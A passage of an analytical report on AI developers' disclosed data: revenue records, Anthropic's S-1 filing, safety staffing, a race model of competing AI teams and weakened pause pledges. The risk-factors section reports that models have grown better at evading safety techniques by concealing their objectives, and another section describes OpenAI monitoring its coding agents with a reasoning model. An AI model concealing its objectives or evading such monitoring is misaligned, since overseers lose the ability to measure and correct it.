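| Funding rounds | 60 | Equity, debt, valuation, whether the deal has closed |
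| Staff counts | 51 | Staff of a whole company or of one division |
| Usage reports | 51 | Active users, messages, volume of text processed |
| Compute spend | 14 | Yearly spending on computing power, mostly rented |

The database covers companies that train their own models as a core part of their business. As You and colleagues explain, cloud providers, chip makers and data vendors such as Scale AI fall into separate categories. Epoch AI has also left out Alibaba for now because too little data is available.

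Coverage is best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI. Google is harder to cover because most of its business is not AI. Epoch AI's headcounts for Google and OpenAI are not directly comparable, because it counts only Google's main AI division, whereas OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside that division.

The only confidence ratings are now "confident" and "likely", and they depend on both a figure's source and how specific it is. Only 17 of the 74 revenue records cite a second source.

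A funding record can have a high confidence rating even if the money has not arrived. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages. Epoch AI lists the full $100 billion as equity funding and rates the record "confident", but says in its notes that the deal is probably cancelled or on hold. The website's charts leave out unfinished deals, but someone who downloads the table and adds up the column could easily include this one, a mistake much like treating a contract ceiling as a payment.

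### One revenue figure, from source to entry

The documentation uses a record called "OpenAI September 50B" as an example. In late September 2026, Axios and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $70 billion. Annualized revenue extrapolates a company's recent revenue, often for a single month, to a full year.

A Financial Times report then replaced that figure with $50 billion. The higher number came from an investor analysis that tried to add sales by OpenAI's cloud partners, including money they had not shared with OpenAI. Epoch AI's staff entered $50 billion as of September 30, marked the source as a media report, explained the correction in the notes and rated the figure "likely". The example dates the report September 8, before the events in the notes, so the date is either a mistake or a value from another record.

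A reader who saw only the rating would not know that the estimate had fallen by $20 billion, or why, so anyone reusing the data should read the notes too.

The same accounting question affects comparisons with Anthropic. Futurum Group cautions in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before subtracting partners' shares, which makes it look larger beside companies that report net. Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $67 billion, which looks a third larger than OpenAI's if OpenAI's figure is $50 billion, but slightly smaller if it is $70 billion.

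### Anthropic's filing and the earlier estimates

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. No comparable document exists for OpenAI, its main rival. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

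Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). These figures can be used to check outsiders' earlier estimates.

According to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $5 billion by July. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate, Anthropic made about $1.2 billion in the first half of the year if "by July" means the start of the month, or about $1.1 billion if it means the end.

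Mowshowitz puts growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 45%, so second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion. Subtracting that from the half-year total leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, had cited reports of $4.8 billion four months before the filing became public.

| Period | Outside estimate | Figure based on the filing |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.1–1.2 billion | $1.16 billion |
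| First quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | About $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026, annualized | $47 billion (late May) | About $46 billion |

The estimates closely matched Anthropic's figures, but they were not independent of the company because they came from its executives' statements and from documents or insiders that reporters had found. The match shows that outsiders passed on Anthropic's numbers accurately. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's accounting was correct, or whether estimates for OpenAI, whose reported revenue had just fallen by $20 billion, are as reliable.

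Franzen gives Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs as $8.95 billion for the half-year, 3.8 times the $2.33 billion of a year earlier. This is also close to the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates for spending on computing power. But Epoch AI updated its database in November, after the filing, so the estimate may partly rely on the filing.

The net loss in Anthropic's filing is a poor guide to its business. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because its rising valuation made its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) worth more. Franzen puts the operating loss at $693 million. A database with a single field for "loss" could therefore overstate the operating loss by a factor of more than 100.

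### Government customers and risk

Neither Epoch AI's fields nor Franzen's breakdown of the filing gives the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from governments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of all revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Even a list of Anthropic's largest customers could therefore omit an agency that buys Claude through a cloud provider.

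Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. If the Pentagon had paid the full amount in equal instalments, Anthropic would have received $50 million every six months, or 0.3% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. By comparison, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found violating its usage policies.

A defence tie can affect a developer's finances far more than the contract's value suggests, because a dispute can affect sales to other buyers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

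Risk factors take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI and acknowledges that some of its staff share the concern. It also says that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Nolan adds that the models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

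These statements are unusually frank for a company trying to sell shares. Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A figure for safety spending would help to settle that disagreement, but Franzen's list of costs gives no separate amount for it. The list covers computing, personnel ($3.15 billion), and sales, marketing and partnerships ($3.17 billion).

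### Who counts as safety staff

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and estimate their full-time technical staff, counting each person once. Its definition covers teams that study topics such as these:

- supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- interpretability
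- keeping control of a model that may be misaligned
- modelling risks

It also asked companies to separate longer-term research from immediate product safety, such as stopping "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

| Company | Teams named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
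| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | Not given |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | Not given |

The other four companies did not return the survey. The Index notes "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which could mean that the company has no such team or has not described one.

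Z.ai's count of safety staff depends heavily on how safety work is defined. Its Safety Center works on jailbreaks, safety classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests or answers) and controls for its online services, all of which are immediate product safety. Z.ai has at least ten safety staff under a broad definition, but it may have none under a definition limited to longer-term research. Calculating the share of technical staff who work on safety would also require the company's total number of technical staff.

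Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan. The number classed as safety staff is missing, so their share of the total cannot be calculated.

Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of the 5,300 staff worked on alignment science and interpretability, and another 300 on red teaming and safeguards. The safety share would be 2.8% under the narrow definition, which counts only the first group, and 8.5% under the broad one, which counts both. The denominator is also debatable, because it includes sales and office staff. Dividing by technical staff alone would raise both percentages.

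Job advertisements provide some of the information that the companies do not disclose. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's advertisements daily, so a researcher could define safety work and count the matching vacancies each month. These counts would show whom the companies wanted to hire, but not how many safety researchers they had or how many had left.

### Why a share of papers is hard to work out

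Outsiders can see published research more easily than staff lists. The Future of Life Institute includes technical safety research among its indicators of existential safety, and its evidence on companies' strategies also describes their research plans. Anthropic's 2023 plan has six parts, including interpretability, tests for dangerous failures and evaluations of AI's effects on society.

Research on how AI affects jobs would count as safety work under Anthropic's plan, but it does not resemble any of the topics in the institute's survey question. Someone compiling a database would probably find more safety papers using Anthropic's list than using the institute's topics.

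OpenAI told the institute that it now shares unfinished safety work on an Alignment Blog, with posts on subjects such as training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour. A count of safety research limited to formal papers would miss these posts, but counting everything would give a short post the same weight as a project that took a year.

Even with a complete list of safety papers, nobody outside Anthropic could work out what share of its research they represent, because outsiders don't know how much research the company does in total, including work it keeps private. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold research that makes models more capable, and fewer reasons to withhold safety research. If a company published only safety research, safety would account for 100% of its published papers, even if it took up a small part of its researchers' time.

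Safety research would therefore probably account for a larger share of a company's papers than of its staff. The gap may be widening, since Anthropic's models now do some of its safety research and a small team could publish far more than it used to.

### Computing power and grants

Anthropic spends 2.8 times as much on computing as on personnel, so a count of safety staff leaves out the larger input. Decent data exists on total computing power. Epoch AI, which also keeps spending records, estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, with a range of uncertainty for each, but it has no field for the portion that goes to safety. One percent of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 would have been about $90 million.

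Existing spending records are too coarse to break down into separate categories afterwards. Epoch AI's entry for OpenAI in 2022 lists a combined $416 million for "computing and data", and the quotation in its notes describes this figure as a projection.

A company that disclosed how much computing power it uses for safety would have to decide what to include. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with a frontier-class reasoning model, running at maximum effort, that reads each agent's full conversation history. This must use a good deal of computing power. If OpenAI counted monitoring as safety work, its total could be much larger than for research alone, and would grow whenever staff used more agents, even with no new research.

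Grants to outsiders are easier to add up because companies announce them. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million, about 80 minutes of revenue at its September rate, to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute.

In March, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, said it would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. The money is part of a $25 billion commitment that also covers health. Resilience includes industry standards and independent testing as well as safety research.

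OpenAI's announced outside support for safety could be anywhere from 0.015% to 2% of its annualized revenue of $50 billion. The higher figure overstates the share because it includes the whole $1 billion and counts the nonprofit's money as the company's. Both figures exclude OpenAI's spending on its own safety teams, which it has not disclosed and which may well be larger than the grant.

### Whether inputs are worth counting

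A fair criticism of these counts is that staff, papers and chips are not results. Ten good researchers may achieve more than a hundred poor ones, and a company with more dangerous models needs to do more safety work to reach the same level of risk. The AI Safety Index's reviewers, for example, credited the three leading companies' research but found no explicit safety strategy at any of them.

The usual reply is that inputs are harder to misrepresent than policies. Four leading developers weakened their commitments to pause by rewriting documents, but a company that wants to report a hundred more researchers has to hire them.

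A developer can, however, relabel existing staff as safety staff. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is safety work, but it also shows the developer what its product can do. Staff who filter abusive requests protect both the public and the company's reputation. Without a fixed definition and some outside check, a developer could inflate its safety headcount nearly as easily as it could improve a policy on paper. A securities filing would be a better source for the number than a voluntary survey, because investors can sue over false statements in a filing.

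Input counts are probably most useful for following one company over time. If a developer doubled its workforce while its alignment team shrank, that would be a warning sign under almost any definition. Input counts may also become more useful as results get harder to measure, which Anthropic told investors to expect.

The Future of Life Institute could publicly grade refusals to answer its question about staff, which would give companies a reason to provide a number.

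## What the records show about competition between developers

Frontier developers clearly compete for customers, and two of them refer to their rivals in their safety policies. There is less evidence that competition makes developers skip precautions they would otherwise take, which is the main worry about a race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams that each want to build a powerful AI first and can get ahead by taking less care. Fitzgerald and colleagues designed parts of their 2020 survey to supply real data for this model. They counted projects, used each project's size as a rough proxy for its capability, and recorded goals because teams with conflicting goals may mind more if a rival wins.

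### The race model

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, set at random | 0 to µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with cutting safety | Above 0 |
| s | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

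In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

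Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, it scores 1.1. The other team could match that only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has no reason to try. If the leader took any more care, the other team could overtake it. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

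With enmity of 0.5, the second team has less reason to gamble, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a smaller gap means more risk.

The next table shows averages over all possible capabilities, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 2. At that value, the range of possible capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

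| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk for two reasons. If nobody knows any team's capabilities, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut leaves the team worse off only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely with more rivals. If everyone's capabilities are public, adding teams usually narrows the gap between first and second place. With n teams, the average gap is µ/(n + 1), so when µ is 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

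Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, the same level of enmity between all teams, and a disaster risk that depends only on the winner's care. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements, such as uncertain information about rivals and levels of enmity that vary between teams. The model is most useful for showing which facts about a field would matter.

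### The case against publishing data on rivals

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take less care. This is an argument against publishing some of the data in these records. Of these data, estimates of computing power are probably closest to capability in the model's sense.

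Developers already know much about their own capabilities, though, so public data would mostly move them from the middle column to the right-hand one. That move adds about eight percentage points with two teams and enmity of 1, but less than one point with five teams.

Publishing can lower the risk. If µ (how much capability matters) is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams face a 56% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 42% risk when everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour sharing information where both capability and enmity matter little, and secrecy where either matters more. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

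Developers can also test each other's released models without a public database. The argument for secrecy is strongest for unreleased models, and these records contain little about them. Anthropic made a similar argument for redacting METR's October assessment.

Publishing safety data raises a different problem, which the model leaves out. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A scorecard that exposes a careless rival could therefore give OpenAI grounds to lower its own standards. But a joint pause would need much the same information, because without it nobody could check that the others had stopped. On balance, the case for publishing safety and military data is much stronger than the case for publishing detailed estimates of what unreleased models can do.

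### The field in 2020

Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, 30 were small, 23 small-medium, 13 medium, 2 medium-large and 4 large. The largest had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that size may be a misleading guide to capability, which also depends on talent, money, computing power and choosing the right technical approach.

It is therefore debatable how many teams to include in the model. With µ = 2, enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, the model's risk of disaster is 97% with 72 teams and 50% with four. Four is the more sensible number, because the model gives every team the same chance of being strong, but a hobbyist had no realistic chance of matching DeepMind.

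Even four may be too many. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were academic brain-simulation efforts with a shared research strategy, and Henry Markram started both. The other two, DeepMind and OpenAI, were working together on AGI safety at the time.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found many other links between projects. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET. Marcus Hutter, who led the AIXI project, was on leave at DeepMind. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was the parent organisation of two projects, and OpenAI and Microsoft Research AI were both affiliated with Microsoft. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw signs of a community working at least partly towards common goals, and thought a dangerous race might be avoidable.

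The links were less common among the projects that the wider search added, so the field was less connected than the first survey had suggested. Some links are also poor evidence of cooperation. For example, a researcher who moves to another laboratory may take ideas along and then compete with former colleagues.

The evidence on China has a similar weakness. China led five projects and was a partner in four others, and the United States was involved in six of those nine. Fitzgerald and colleagues took this to suggest a relationship "more cooperative than competitive". But under their rules, a satellite office was enough to make a country a partner. Baidu's and Tencent's laboratories, for example, each counted as being in two countries. A company may open a laboratory abroad to recruit its rivals' researchers.

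The survey's other hopeful sign was that many projects, especially the larger ones, said they wanted to benefit humanity. Shared goals should reduce hostility, but perhaps not by much, because two developers can both want AI to help everyone and still each believe the other would handle it badly.

### The field in 2026

The number of competitors still depends on which companies one counts. Under the same assumptions as before, the model gives a risk of 33% for three teams (for example, the top three in the Future of Life Institute's Index) and 78% for all nine companies it grades.

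The comparison with 2020 is clearer without the brain-simulation projects. Two large companies were openly trying to build AGI then, and at least three are now among the leading developers. Part of the increase is because the 2020 survey excluded most deep learning groups, but Anthropic and xAI were founded after 2020.

The leaders also seem close in capability. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. Similar restrictions then applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model before the Index came out in July, so two developers had reached a level that alarmed the government at nearly the same time. The Pentagon also treated the American companies as near substitutes when it replaced Anthropic.

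Open models may narrow the gap further. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, as arguing that openness makes a race closer because everyone can start from the same code. For instance, a weaker developer can build on DeepSeek's published weights.

Links between developers are now more commercial than scientific. For example, Google sells Anthropic's Claude through its cloud marketplace, so it makes money when a competitor does well. In the model, that should lower Google's enmity towards Anthropic. Relations between US and Chinese developers look worse. None of the nine companies is a joint US–Chinese project, and US officials accuse all three Chinese companies of military ties.

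These changes mostly point towards more risk than in 2020. But the number of developers and how close they are to each other cannot show whether any of them took less care as a result. Two other kinds of evidence address that question more directly.

### Pledges to pause

The July 2026 Index documents how four developers changed their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
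|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay deployment if safety procedures cannot keep up (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Deploy only models with a risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) |
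| Google DeepMind | "Would" put deployment or development on hold | "May" do so in the second version; no commitment in the third |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical threshold | "Develop with mitigations" (April 2026) |

In the table, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's new wording mentions competitors. Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their promises, but the passages the institute quotes do not give competition as a reason. One of the Index's reviewers thought all the developers had adopted the idea that strict rules need not apply when competitors don't follow similar ones, but the quoted text clearly supports this only for Anthropic and OpenAI.

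Anthropic's condition closely resembles the model's rule for public capabilities, under which a leader can take more care when it is further ahead. OpenAI's clause resembles the process that Armstrong and colleagues describe for reaching the equilibrium, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. But OpenAI can make such a change only if it acknowledges it publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

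Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The policy argues that if one responsible developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

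This argument is plausible for a single company, but every company can make it. In the model, if each leading company waits for the others to pause, none of them does, even if all would prefer that everyone paused.

People disagree about how much Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call the update the policy's most significant yet. They say the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability. An Anthropic insider argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

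The insider admits that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Both accounts may be accurate. If so, the policy depended on rivals from early on, but staff did not always make this clear to outsiders.

A newspaper headline attributed the change to competitive pressure. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this explanation leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong".

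### Other reasons to rewrite a pledge

Companies also revise policies because the old ones worked badly. Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its policy drew on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Outsiders can't easily separate this reason from competitive pressure, since a company might find a rule unworkable because its competitors don't follow it.

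New laws are another possible cause. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A firm but voluntary promise to stop could therefore become a legal duty, which gives a company's lawyers a good reason to soften it. This might help explain Meta's rewrite in April 2026. It fits OpenAI's change less well, because OpenAI made it in April 2025, before California passed the law.

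A company may also find it convenient to blame its rivals. Heidy Khlaaf's complaint to The Intercept about self-serving risk forecasts covered "a purported AI arms race" too. Customers and governments that believe a race is under way may be more willing to forgive a company for dropping a promise and to pay for its next model.

A developer that weakened its pledge only because of competition should strengthen it again if others adopt strict rules. That would be the best test of whether competition was the reason, but none of the four has faced it yet because they all weakened their pledges.

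### The work that Anthropic declined

The second piece of evidence is how quickly other companies took on classified military work after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI made its deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Sam Altman admitted that it was "definitely rushed". His admission is especially relevant because the model is about teams that take less care in order to be first.

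However, a company can rush a contract without rushing its safety tests. OpenAI was extending an existing relationship with the Pentagon, which had set the deadline. The Intercept describes all three rivals as signing quickly, but the evidence of haste is mainly about OpenAI. News of Google's agreement came only in late April, about two months after OpenAI's.

The prize also differed from the one in the model, where the race ends once one team builds a transformative AI. The Pentagon signed with several suppliers, and Anthropic's original agreement was worth at most a tiny share of its revenue. This competition looks more like an ordinary market, where a customer who dislikes one seller's terms goes to another.

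Competition can still weaken safety, because a company that insists on a limit may lose the work to one that doesn't. Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI off classified networks. Anthropic lost the contract, but its restrictions largely survived if the similar limits that OpenAI says it secured are effective.

Military customers may also push suppliers to work more carefully. Armed forces need software that behaves predictably, and the Pentagon's request for risk forecasts in its 2025 agreements is consistent with that need. A developer that wants repeat business has a reason to test thoroughly.

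Reliability and safety differ somewhat. To a commander, a reliable model may be one that carries out every lawful order, which would explain why the Pentagon proposed "minimal refusal rates" to OpenAI. Defence customers probably encourage testing for errors and sabotage, but they seem less likely to reward a model that refuses a dangerous request or a company that delays a useful product.

### Signs of coordination

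Rivals in the model can leave the equilibrium by making an agreement, and developers have shown some interest in one. Google DeepMind's chief executive has joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting a conditional pause. But no company has offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals don't specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic, acting on its own, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its share price rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors' short-run reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition makes restraint too expensive.

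The rise may have had other causes. For example, investors could have taken the delay as a sign that the unreleased model was very strong.

Dario Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that these include outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Legislation would address the model's central problem better than a voluntary promise because it would bind rivals at the same time, but it would be less effective if it covered only American companies.

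Pausing releases is also only a limited restraint. In the model, the danger comes from building a powerful AI, whether or not the public can use it. A developer that withholds an AI system can keep using it internally, including for research on the next one, and its rivals then know less about how far ahead it is.

The pause is consistent with Anthropic's February policy, which commits the company to delay while it believes it has a significant lead. Version 3.4, the latest listed on the policy page as of its December 2 update (Anthropic, 2026), took effect in July and still has the appendix on competitors. A rival's release of a comparable model during the pause would be a harder test, because the February wording would no longer commit Anthropic to wait.
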